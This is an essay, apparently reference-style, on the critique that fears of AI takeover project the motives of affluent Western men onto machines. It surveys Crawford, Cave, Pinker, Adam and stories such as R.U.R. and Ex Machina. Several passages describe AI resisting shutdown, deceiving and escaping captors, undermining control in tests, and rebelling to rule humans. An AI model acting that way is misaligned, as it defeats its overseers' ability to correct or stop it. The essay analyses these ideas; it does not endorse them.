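# Gender, class and the makers of AI: whose assumptions shape the debate about AI risk

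## What the critique claims

Proponents of the projection critique argue that people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day seize power are reading their own motives into the machines. The people who give these warnings belong to a narrow group, mostly affluent Western men who work in or near the technology industry. Scholars, journalists and fiction writers have made versions of the critique since the mid-2010s, as part of a wider argument over whether AI could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it.

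A much-quoted version of the critique appears in two sentences of "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", an article that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, published in The New York Times in June 2016. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps, for them, the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already face bias, she added, "the threats are here". The blog Boing Boing, which reprinted the passage, listed racist sentencing software and biased hiring tools among those threats. In a Twitter post shared by the University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse, Crawford said the article was about why "billionaires" fear such a predator, so the argument was about class from the start, as well as race and gender.

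Crawford cautiously qualifies the claim with "perhaps", and nothing in the passage rules out the predator. Others have gone further. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that takeover stories project the psychology of alpha males onto machines, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that they describe capitalism.

### The terms of the dispute

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells the book's best-known example, in which engineers ask an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI turns everything into paper clips, including humanity, and it has another reason to remove people because they can switch it off.

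That story is an example of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Official documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively give control away as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people who use the phrase typically have a takeover in mind, but argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. The projection critique is aimed at the idea of machines that want power. It applies much less to a society that hands over its decisions bit by bit, because that scenario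 requires no motive in the machine.

Bostrom defines an existential risk in *Existential Risk* as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, so a takeover that left everyone alive could still qualify.

Two research communities disagree about how much any of this should count. AI safety centres on loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics, which most of the critics are closer to, centres on discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keyword counts to identify 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. But by the same keyword count, about half of the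 researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, so the divide seems to be between groups of collaborators more than between topics.

Ethics researchers say that talk of unlikely extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms already happening, a charge Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Those on the engineering side reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything a programmer can build.

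### A chain of four claims

Critics seldom lay the argument out step by step, but taken together it has four links:

1. A narrow group makes AI and tells the public what to expect of it.
2. That group pictures AI in its own image.
3. It reads its own motives into the machine it has pictured.
4. Its fears then set the agenda for everyone else.

Whether a narrow group builds AI and tells the public about it can largely be settled by counting staff, authors, signatories and people quoted in the press. Critics have to say who belongs to that group, and they differ. Crawford defined it by wealth, race and sex. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* defines it by occupation, saying that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Grba (2026) defines it more broadly still, arguing that the same speculative thinking drives the AI industry and feeds the academic study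 of existential hazards.

It is also not enough to count the people who are worried about AI without counting those who are not. Besides Crawford, Undark quotes three people who played down the danger: Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. All three are prominent men in or near the field. If such men supply most of the dismissals as well as most of the warnings, their predominance shows whose views on AI get heard but explains little about why some of them are afraid.

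The best support for the claim that this group imagines AI in its own image would be a trait that appears in its scenarios but not in other people's. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer partial support. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that human-like pictures of AI prevail. Many of the papers set machines against humans in tests and games, or tie the loss of control to consciousness. In one, AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. But modelling AI on human beings in general is different from modelling it on rich men. The sample also leaves out books, blogs and commentaries, which the reviewers say dominate the debate. Scenarios would undermine the claim if they looked much the same whoever wrote them, or if they worked without any human-like trait.

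The critique rests mainly on its claim about motives, which is also the hardest to test because nobody can directly observe whether people are projecting their own motives onto AI. *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* (DAME magazine, 2023) charges technology pundits with presuming that one either conquers AI or succumbs to it. One way to test such a charge is to remove every human-like wish for status or dominance from the takeover argument and see whether any of the argument remains. Defenders think much of it does. The hypothetical paper-clip machine has no pride or ambition and removes people only because they are in the way. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

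*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that current systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Unless the design of the tests produced that behaviour, it counts against the view that the motive exists only in the observer's mind.

Fear of losing rank could also explain Crawford's observation, without assuming that people project hidden motives onto machines. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that affluent white men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, and so have the most to lose from machines that might be more intelligent still. If this explanation is right, people outside the elite should worry less, which researchers can test with surveys.

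The fear has reached the political agenda. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists the laws and codes that now name loss of control. They include California's Senate Bill 53, which counts it among the critical safety incidents that AI developers must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bareis and colleagues add that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023.

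None of this shows that a narrow group's fears put the subject there, or that other subjects lost out. Robert Hart, who wrote the Undark article, complained that critics offered no evidence of distraction beyond intuition, and he suspected the opposite effect. His example was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, founded with $13 million secured largely by a sister centre for existential risk. Cave wrote his critique of intelligence at the Leverhulme Centre. One case proves little about funding in general, but it is the kind of evidence the dispute needs.

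Some of the links can also hold when others fail. A narrow group might dominate the debate and still reason well about machines, or it might project its motives onto them while legislators ignore the group. Only the full causal account, from who builds AI to what parliaments discuss, requires all four links.

### Three different conclusions

Critics draw three conclusions from this chain, often together: the fear has a social origin, it is false, and it gets too much weight. These are separate claims. Suppose, for example, that the owners of some seafront villas warn that the sea wall is about to fail.

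Some people in a town may worry about a wall only because their own houses stand behind it. If the wall is in fact cracked and the town is spending a sensible sum on repairs, their fear has a social origin, but it is true and gets the right weight. Now suppose a surveyor misreads a gauge, and everyone in town, rich or poor, believes a sound wall is failing. The council pays for a cheap inspection, which is reasonable given what it knows. This fear is false, but no group's interests produced it and nobody has overspent. Finally, the wall may really be weak, as the whole town can see, and the council may spend its entire budget on it while the drinking water makes people ill. That fear is true and has no special social origin, but it gets too much weight.

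The literature on AI contains fairly clear examples of both kinds of critique, those that explain a fear and those that dispute its truth. Cave explains where the fear of intelligent machines comes from and does not try to refute it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges each step in the argument for extinction: the runaway growth of machine intelligence, the superintelligence that results, and its lethal misalignment with human aims. Whether that challenge succeeds does not depend on who first had the fear. An article in Noema also examines the possible routes to extinction by a rogue AI and concludes that the outcome is unlikely, though not impossible.

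The most common arguments are about how much weight different risks deserve. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature a few months after the Times article, Crawford and Calo (2016) complained that there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of AI systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. Their examples included crime prediction that may lead police to concentrate on marginalised communities, and poor loan applicants who never learn why a lender turned them down. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned the priority that extinction had gained that year, arguing that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it. In The Atlantic, Myers West and Kak pointed to patients whom algorithms had wrongly denied health cover and to target selection in war.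 None of these examples rules out an AI takeover.

In a February 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot likens warnings of AI doom to the apocalyptic prophecies of earlier ages, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Even if the likeness is real, this inference needs the further premise that a fear with such a source is probably unfounded. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and it works only under conditions that a likeness alone does not establish.

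### Older roots: whose knowledge?

The question of whose outlook AI embodies is older than the worry about superintelligence. The famous critics of early AI, such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, mostly asked whether AI could succeed. Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, objected that these critiques did not address race, class or gender. Philosophers traditionally write about knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where p is a fact and S could be anybody. Feminist philosophers of knowledge asked who S was. Alison Adam, who taught computing in Manchester, asked the same question about AI in her book *Artificial Knowing* (1998).

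Adam's main example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense by typing in a vast number of everyday facts. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes one entry, which says that a driver less than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a speeding ticket. The engineers tagged this as "knowledge", while they entered minority opinions as "beliefs". Yet a driver's race, age, gender and type of car may all affect the odds of a ticket. The builders called the untagged contents "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", and Adam's point was that those builders were mostly white, middle-class, professional men. She found a similar problem in Soar, a system modelled on human problem-solving that was based on young male students at a single American technical college. Adam also sketched alternatives, including a legal advice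 program that would show a user similar past cases and let her decide whether to sue.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe reached a related conclusion through fieldwork among builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she traced some of the systems' failures to their builders' tacit assumptions. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, Vendramin connects Adam's work with Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledges, according to which every observer sees from a particular position. Keyes and Creel think the concern still applies to today's systems, which learn from sources such as Wikipedia and Flickr rather than hand-typed facts, because those sources also reflect partial viewpoints.

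Unlike the later critics, Adam could examine the entries of an existing system, Cyc, so her evidence that builders' assumptions enter their systems is good for the cases she studied. But that evidence concerns knowledge, while the projection critique concerns motives, mostly those of machines that nobody has built. Her finding could also support the fear of a takeover. If builders pass their outlook on to what they build, domineering builders might produce domineering machines, and the fear would be true even though it had a social origin.

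## How intelligence came to be pictured as male, white and entitled to rule

Adam criticised Cyc's builders for taking their own knowledge for everybody's. Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre, has a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". Scholars of AI have written a great deal about how to define it, but Cave asks what people have used it for. He argues that they have repeatedly used it to justify some people's rule over others. If he is right, people who worry about very intelligent machines may be drawing on that history more than they realise.

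### From natural masters to IQ tests

The history begins with Aristotle, who defended the social order he lived in, whereas his teacher Plato had proposed that philosophers should be kings in an imagined state. In the *Politics*, Aristotle held that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to obey, because they differ in their capacity to reason. He thought that men who work with their minds have more of this capacity than men who work with their bodies, men more than women, and humans more than animals. He also held that anyone who lacked it was a slave by nature and better off under a master.

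According to Cave, for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones from God or from their fathers. He dates the revival of Aristotle's idea to the seventeenth century and gives two main political causes. Republicans who wanted to end hereditary rule needed some other ground for authority, which Thomas Jefferson found in a natural aristocracy of "virtue and talents". European states also needed to justify conquering other continents. They could argue that the people who lived there were mentally inferior and so unable to govern themselves, which made taking their land seem almost a duty. The historian Michael Adas, whom Cave quotes, writes that some Victorians thought this supposed backwardness justified even the extermination of the Tasmanians.

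Nineteenth-century scientists later tried to measure intelligence, starting with skull size, which they abandoned when the facts did not fit. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton set out to show that mental ability is hereditary and decides who succeeds in life. He believed that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and he coined the word "eugenics" for helping the "more suitable" to outbreed everyone else.

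In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test that resembled a modern IQ test. He designed it to find children who needed special teaching, not to rank people finely, but American psychologists used it for ranking. Lewis Terman of Stanford published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that research would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Terman's circle went on to test 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place "Nordic" Americans at the top of a scale and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then it had helped to bring about much stricter immigration laws.

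Powerful people repeatedly cited their intelligence to defend their rank. That does not make the concept of intelligence meaningless, and Cave takes no position on the science. His history suggests that the link between intellect and rule is weaker than his later argument requires. Piety and noble birth were used to justify hierarchies for far longer, so intelligence seems to be one of a series of excuses.

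He says openly that he is assuming the old belief still shapes how people think. In support, he cites studies in which people, including American college students and Dutch schoolteachers, associated racial groups with different levels of intelligence. But someone can hold that prejudice without thinking that intelligent people have a right to govern.

### From superior intellect to fear

Cave explains the fear of superintelligence in only a few paragraphs. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

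1. People in the West have long believed that the more intelligent have a right to rule the less intelligent.
2. Affluent white men have justified their own position by claiming to be the more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than they are.
4. By their own standard, it would then have a right to rule them.
5. They therefore have the most to lose from it, and fear it most.

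In Cave's view, such men must either give up their place to the machines or abandon the belief that put them there, which is that intelligence entitles people to rule.

The explanation is neat, but its premises need not lead to fear. A man who sincerely believed that the most intelligent should rule might welcome a superintelligence as the rightful ruler. He would be afraid only if he cared more about his rank than about the principle. The explanation also implies, though Cave does not test this, that among people of the same wealth, race and sex, those who think the cleverest should govern ought to be more afraid of AI than those who do not.

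A larger difficulty is that people who argue that superintelligence is dangerous use "intelligence" in a different sense. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom uses it in roughly the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Neither definition implies that an intelligent agent has a right to anything, but an agent can be dangerous without having such a right.

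The takeover argument depends on a claim about power, that a machine much better than people at achieving its goals could achieve them against human resistance. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the idea that the clever should rule is wicked.

Colonial history can support the fear of AI as well as explain it. Cave points out that H. G. Wells made the connection in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), with Martians instead of machines. Wells's narrator compares the invasion to what Europeans did to the Tasmanians. The Tasmanians had good reason to fear the Europeans, whatever they thought about intellect and the right to rule. Their case also makes it harder to guess who would fear AI today. People whose ancestors lost their land to better-armed strangers might worry less about being ruled by AI because they already have masters, as Cave suggests, or more because they know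 what happened to their ancestors.

Another of Cave's arguments weakens the takeover scenario more. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and an open letter signed by some 8,000 people repeated the claim. Cave thinks it is false unless "intelligence" includes every human talent. Even Galton believed that achievement also took zeal and hard work, and the psychologist Ian Deary lists wisdom, leadership and charisma among the things that intelligence tests do not measure. If taking over a country requires allies and charisma, a machine that is only very clever might fail to do it.

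Defenders can answer that their definition of intelligence already includes whatever helps an agent reach its goals, including charm. That is reasonable, but it means they can no longer infer from a system's brilliance at mathematics that it would also be good at persuading generals, and they have to show each ability separately.

### The smartest one on the block

Pamela McCorduck had known the founders of AI since 1960, when as a student she typed a textbook manuscript for two of them. In *Panic and Privilege*, an excerpt from her 2019 memoir, McCorduck (2020) recalls the surge of alarmed books and articles about AI in the mid-2010s. Laughing about the writers with her friends, she said, "These guys have always been the smartest one on the block," and now something smarter might come along.

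McCorduck says very few women reacted in the same way. One who joined the discussion, the geriatrician Louise Aronson, suggested that robot carers might be good for old people. McCorduck also borrows an idea from the film critic Laura Mulvey, who argued in 1975 that films show women as objects for men to look at and seldom as people with purposes of their own. McCorduck thinks the alarmed men see AI as such an object, and that the idea of it acting for itself frightens them because it threatens their control.

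McCorduck had watched the world she described for half a century, which gives her account some weight, but she did not count articles or interview the people who wrote them. Her group also differs slightly from Crawford's, since at one point she writes of "white or Asian" male intelligence. In the same excerpt she raises worries of her own, which a person can share without ever having been the smartest one on the block. A driverless car may need millions of lines of code, and she asks who would notice if a part of it went wrong. She also asks what will happen when people connect systems that nobody can fully understand to things that matter.

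Her anecdote fits another explanation at least as well. People who have done well by being clever may overrate what cleverness can do. They would then exaggerate the danger from a clever machine, even if they didn't feel that it threatened their status and had no hidden wish to dominate. This is close to what Cave calls the fetishisation of intelligence. It is a more modest charge than projection, and easier to check, because it concerns what people believe rather than what they secretly want.

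Intelligence has been seen as a mark of class as well as of race and sex. Cave notes that writers on automation often warn that this wave, unlike earlier ones, will reach the middle class. Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) has a chapter on white-collar jobs at risk, and in 2019 Forbes asked in a headline whether AI would put lawyers out of business. Cave argues that professionals have long treated intelligence as the mark of their class, so when engineers call a machine intelligent, it seems natural that it will replace professionals. He allows that the worry may be partly justified but doubts that it is in proportion, given research suggesting that AI will do most harm to people who are already marginalised. He quotes the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who includes migrants and the poor among those people.

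The comparison is inexact because Eubanks and the other writers Cave cites on this point mostly study automated decisions, such as who gets welfare or what a search engine shows, and say less about who loses a job. A lawyer may be right to fear for her practice even though a claimant is also right to be angry that a program stopped his benefits. Cave was also writing before chatbots could draft a contract, and the lawyer's worry looks more reasonable now. Showing that newspapers give her too much space and the claimant too little would require a count of the coverage, and Cave has only examples.

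### Who makes AI on screen

Cave later worked with Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney on *Who Makes AI?* (2023), a quantitative study of how a century of popular cinema had portrayed the people who create AI.

Cave and colleagues started with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found 142 from between 1920 and 2020 that featured AI. Of these, 86 showed or mentioned a total of 116 AI researchers. In their full report, they explain that the 107 male researchers include ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs and nine corporations with men in charge. The other nine, or 8% of the total, were female: seven women, an alien in a *Transformers* film and the emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The earliest was Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers*, from 1997. Five of the nine were the employee, wife or daughter of a man who outranked them.

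No woman directed any of the 142 films on her own. This finding depends on the team's decision to classify directors by how they presented themselves when the film came out. The *Matrix* films therefore count as the work of men, although the Wachowski sisters, who made them, are transgender women.

Women make up 8% of the AI makers on screen, compared with 22% in the real workforce, by Cave and colleagues' estimate. The 8% may reflect an old habit of imagining scientists as men more than any particular idea about AI. Cave and colleagues cite a survey by the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in the media, in which women made up 8.6% of the characters who work in computer science, nearly the same share as in AI films. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, also notes that surveys in the second half of the twentieth century consistently found that people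 pictured scientists in general as almost always male.

Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the 116 AI makers as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. Nineteen of the male makers created a human-like AI to satisfy a desire of their own, such as replacing a lost loved one (nine cases) or having an ideal lover (five).

Cave and colleagues use Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) as their example of the type. Its AI scientist, Nathan Bateman, runs a search engine company called Blue Book and is so rich that he lives in a retreat reachable only by helicopter. There he builds female robots alone, programs them with data his company collected illegally, and forces them to serve him as sex robots. He brings in a young employee, Caleb, to meet the latest one, Ava, who eventually kills Nathan and escapes. Cave and colleagues argue that wealth and genius have put Nathan beyond social norms, and that his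 isolation lets him mistreat Caleb as well as the robots.

It is hard to think of a film that suits the projection critique better than Garland's *Ex Machina*, in which Nathan, a rich man, makes a mind to serve his desires, treats it as property, and dies as a result. But Garland does not seem to admire Nathan, so the film is closer to a statement of the critique than an example of men who fail to notice their own motives. A tally of geniuses misses this difference because it counts flattering and damning portraits alike.

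Ava is a prisoner, and Nathan plans to replace her with a better model. Even if he were gentle and modest, she would still have a reason to deceive him and escape as long as he kept her locked up and planned to replace her. Her reason resembles the instrumental convergence that risk theorists describe, and it has little to do with male vanity, except that Nathan's vanity played a part in his locking her up.

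The journal version of *Who makes AI?*, the film study, hypothesizes that films under-represent women as AI researchers. Its concern is that such portrayals affect careers, and it neither addresses beliefs about risk nor claims to. There is some evidence that portrayals have this effect. In another survey by the Geena Davis Institute, 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. Cave had also cited research showing that academic fields that prize raw brilliance have fewer women and fewer African Americans.

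In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Cave says that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately modelled a "genius" persona on film characters like Iron Man. That may well be true of Musk, and it is the closest the team comes to discussing the people in the risk debate. To link films to fears about AI, researchers would have to ask viewers, or the people who sign warnings, what they expect AI to do.

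### The colour of the machine

Films and pictures also give the machine itself a look. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that the look is overwhelmingly white, in colour, in ethnicity or in both. They examine four kinds of image:

- **Humanoid robots.** The most famous is Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, which has a white woman's face and received Saudi citizenship in 2017.
- **Chatbots and voice assistants.** These have no face, but they have a way of speaking. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin tells of a developer on Apple's Siri who asked about African American English while his team was working on other dialects. His boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market".
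- **Stock images.** Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches in April 2020, for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot". Many results of the first were brains and circuits, but the human hands and humanoid robots were white.
- **Film and television.** White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and a white actor voices the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

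Cave and Dihal then offer three interpretations. The simplest is that white designers treat whiteness as the default and reproduce it without thinking. They find this insufficient, because film-makers have often pictured aliens as non-white and could do the same with robots. The emperor Ming in *Flash Gordon* is an East Asian caricature, and critics saw a West Indian caricature in Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars*.

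Cave and Dihal argue that people expect AI to be intelligent, to do professional work and to hold power, and that white culture has long credited white people with all of these. On this view, a white audience cannot imagine Black machines surpassing it, so the machine that comes to conquer humanity looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger. Their remaining interpretation is that white robots would let white families keep their leisure without the women of colour who do much of the domestic work in richer households.

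The idea about expectations bears on the risk debate because, if it is right, people who picture a machine that could overpower them already picture it as white and at the top of a human hierarchy. Cave and Dihal add that such pictures could tilt the debate towards the dangers that AI poses to white middle-class men. Their method is qualitative, and they quote a scholar who calls such evidence more interpretive than tangible. They say that all three readings need more research.

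Quillette's 2021 rebuttal, *The White of the AI*, disputes the paper's evidence. The writer, co-author of a book on AI and robotics, counts 39 images in the paper, 35 of them from the Google searches. The 18 from the second search show fewer than ten different robots, several from more than one angle. The writer also argues that plastic is naturally white and that a white plastic robot suggests race about as much as a white fridge does. Counterexamples include the Japanese robot Kyoko in *Ex Machina*, the Black and Japanese robots in the television series *Westworld*, and Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike robots of himself. The writer adds that the field itself is not so white, since millions of non-white people work in AI.

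Quillette is right that 35 pictures from the searches, some of them repeats, cannot establish how the world imagines AI. But the count of 39 covers only the pictures that the paper reprints. Cave and Dihal also name a long list of film characters, and they acknowledge *Westworld* as a recent exception. Quillette's point about Kyoko is fair, especially since the paper uses a still from the film she appears in.

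The rebuttal also leaves out the experiments that Cave and Dihal cite. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured a small humanoid robot to match the skin of white or Black people and asked participants what race it was. Between 53% and 70%, depending on the experiment, named the race that matched the colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Later experiments used a video game in which players must shoot armed figures and spare unarmed ones. Players showed a similar bias against Black robots and Black people.

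So people do see race in robots, at least when asked to. But those robots had human skin tones, so the experiments do little to weaken the remark about the fridge. The remark about the workforce is a weaker objection, because it mainly counts against the idea that white designers copy themselves, which Cave and Dihal had already found insufficient.

A representative sample of images would show how people picture AI, but not whether that picture makes anyone afraid. Researchers could test this by showing different groups of people the same takeover scenario, illustrated with a white robot, a Black robot or a plain metal box, and asking how likely it seems. If Cave and Dihal are right about whom white audiences can imagine as conquerors, white viewers should find the scenario more likely when it is illustrated with the white robot.

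### The servant who revolts

Stories about AI also inherited an idea from Aristotle, who thought, according to Philosophy Now, that masters would need slaves until tools could move by themselves. The Czech writer Karel Capek imagined a world where they can in his play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in Prague in January 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour.

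*Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) tells the play's story as labour history. The Rossum company makes thousands of artificial workers from organic matter and sells them as labourers and soldiers. Its general manager, Domin, promises that within ten years there will be no poverty and nobody will have to work. The early Robots let machinery crush their limbs because they feel no pain, so a company scientist makes them able to feel it. He also makes a few hundred of them more like humans, and soon afterwards the Robots organise and rebel. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Aristotle had ranked men who work with their hands below those who work with their minds.

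The dialogue in Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* comes very close to the inference that Cave describes. Radius, a Robot with a better brain than any human, tells Domin's wife Helena that people do nothing but talk and give orders. He does not want a master, and says, "I want to be master over people." In their manifesto, the Robots declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than man, and call man a parasite. Domin's plan for dealing with them resembles colonial divide and rule. He will build a factory in every country and make Robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and leave humanity alone.

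When the play reached New York in October 1922, people's interpretations of it depended a good deal on their politics. Higbie found that mainstream reviewers sided with the humans. John Corbin of The New York Times compared the play to a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard about the revolt of "inferior" people against civilisation. Corbin thought the real enemy was the mechanised human being, "dwarfed in intelligence". Another critic saw the Robots as a proletariat that might swamp civilisation by sheer numbers.

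The labour press was more inclined to side with the Robots. The electrical workers' journal summed up the plot as Robots forming a union, taking over the world and running it for Robots. Rosa Knuuti, who wrote for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, explained that the "people" the Robots kill are the ruling class.

These reviews fit poorly with Cave's account. He names *R.U.R.* first among the stories in which intelligent machines rise up, and he explains our fear of them by the belief that superior minds are natural masters. But Corbin and his fellow critics were afraid of being overrun by people they considered stupid. Cave's inference explains the fear of being replaced by a superior, but the critics' reaction fits an older and more ordinary fear that employers and slave owners had, that their inferiors would take revenge. Both fears are about rank, but they otherwise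 have little in common. Higbie argues that the older fear faded from robot stories in the 1930s, when automation became the main worry and the robot turned from a worker into a metal machine that takes workers' jobs.

Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels with the history of real slave revolts. People have long dreamed of a life of ease, she writes, and those who got one did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving a machine a mind, unlike giving it muscle power, raises a serious moral question, because if slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to rebel too. The idea of the artificial slave is very old. Resenha Crítica's review of *AI Narratives*, the book that contains Dihal's chapter, describes another contributor's finding that medieval writers imagined artificial servants who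 spied and policed for the powerful.

Dihal reads the fear of a robot uprising as something like a bad conscience. The owners expect revolt because they know what they would do in the servants' place. This is a form of projection, though a more reasonable one than the critics usually have in mind, since real slaves did revolt. But this reasoning applies only to machines that mind being servants. Bostrom's paper-clip machine resents nothing, so a society that heeded Dihal's warning and treated its machines well would still have to deal with it.

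Race and class seem to affect whose side people take in stories of machine revolt more than whether they can imagine one. Writers in the labour papers of the 1920s welcomed the revolt. Sixty years later the Black Detroit duo Cybotron released "Clear", a dance track that Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, hears as a celebration of machines that take over the world and erase what is human. Both examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that only privileged white men can picture a takeover. The assumption that it would be a tragedy may be unique to the privileged, although in most versions of the story the machines kill the poor as well.

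The danger in a story about AI may be real even if the story is really about something else. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) lists slavery, labour and racism among the themes that writers explore through AI. It adds that fiction lets readers examine whether a fear is plausible, so that they can dismiss unfounded fears and consider far-fetched ones. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called the fear of robots taking over both inspired by science fiction and "perhaps, to some extent, legitimate".

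Capek explains the Robots' wish to dominate as something learned from human beings. Helena had put Radius to work in the factory library, where he read everything. In the last act, in a passage that Higbie quotes, Radius tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be like human beings must kill and dominate, and tells him to "read history." This largely fits the projection critique, since Radius's motives come from human beings, but he acquired them by reading and they are really his own.

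## The argument that fears of takeover project male psychology

Radius, the Robot in Capek's play, wanted to rule people because he had read human history, but Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that real machines would want to. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge, he argued that people who expect machines to want this have mistaken a trait of male primates for a trait of intelligence.

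### The alpha male in the machine

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he argues that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. A machine could therefore outthink every human and have no wish to rule any of them. Pinker attributes history's despots to natural selection, which he says gave humans brain circuits that respond to testosterone. He concludes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that so many technological prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and uninterested in dominating anyone.

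The line about female machines works better as a jibe than as a forecast, because if goals come from outside intelligence, a machine has no more reason to resemble a woman than a man. Some people have taken the idea more literally. Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) repeated it as an equally possible outcome, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since proposed giving AI maternal instincts. Rafizadeh's 2026 column, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, leaves gender out. He suggests that people project status-seeking and dominance onto machines, then wonders whether very high intelligence might favour kindness, since the cleverest people one meets tend to be kind. By Pinker's principle, this is projection too, because it attributes the traits of kind people to machines.

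Some people did hold the view that Pinker attacked. Nearly 200 intellectuals answered the same Edge question about machines that think, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, collected extracts from the computer scientists' answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). In it, the computer designer Danny Hillis predicts that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power", as people are. Joscha Bach agrees with Pinker that the human desire for power comes from primate evolution, but he expects artificial minds to start out with the motives of the companies, groups and individuals that use them, much as Cyc started out with its builders' beliefs.

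Pinker did consider a malevolent human who builds an army of robots. He thought it unlikely, because such a person would need a team of loyal, competent and discreet accomplices and a lot of luck. Capable AI agents might now do some of the accomplices' work, so his argument is less reassuring than it was in 2015.

Pinker's forecasts also date from 2015. He wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and that slow progress would leave plenty of time to add safeguards, as engineers had done with table saws and food processors. Progress has since sped up. Rafizadeh recounts that in 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents working together produced a formal proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a $1 million prize. Faster progress weakens Pinker's claim that there is plenty of time, but it doesn't affect his point about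 motives.

### Elephants and orangutans

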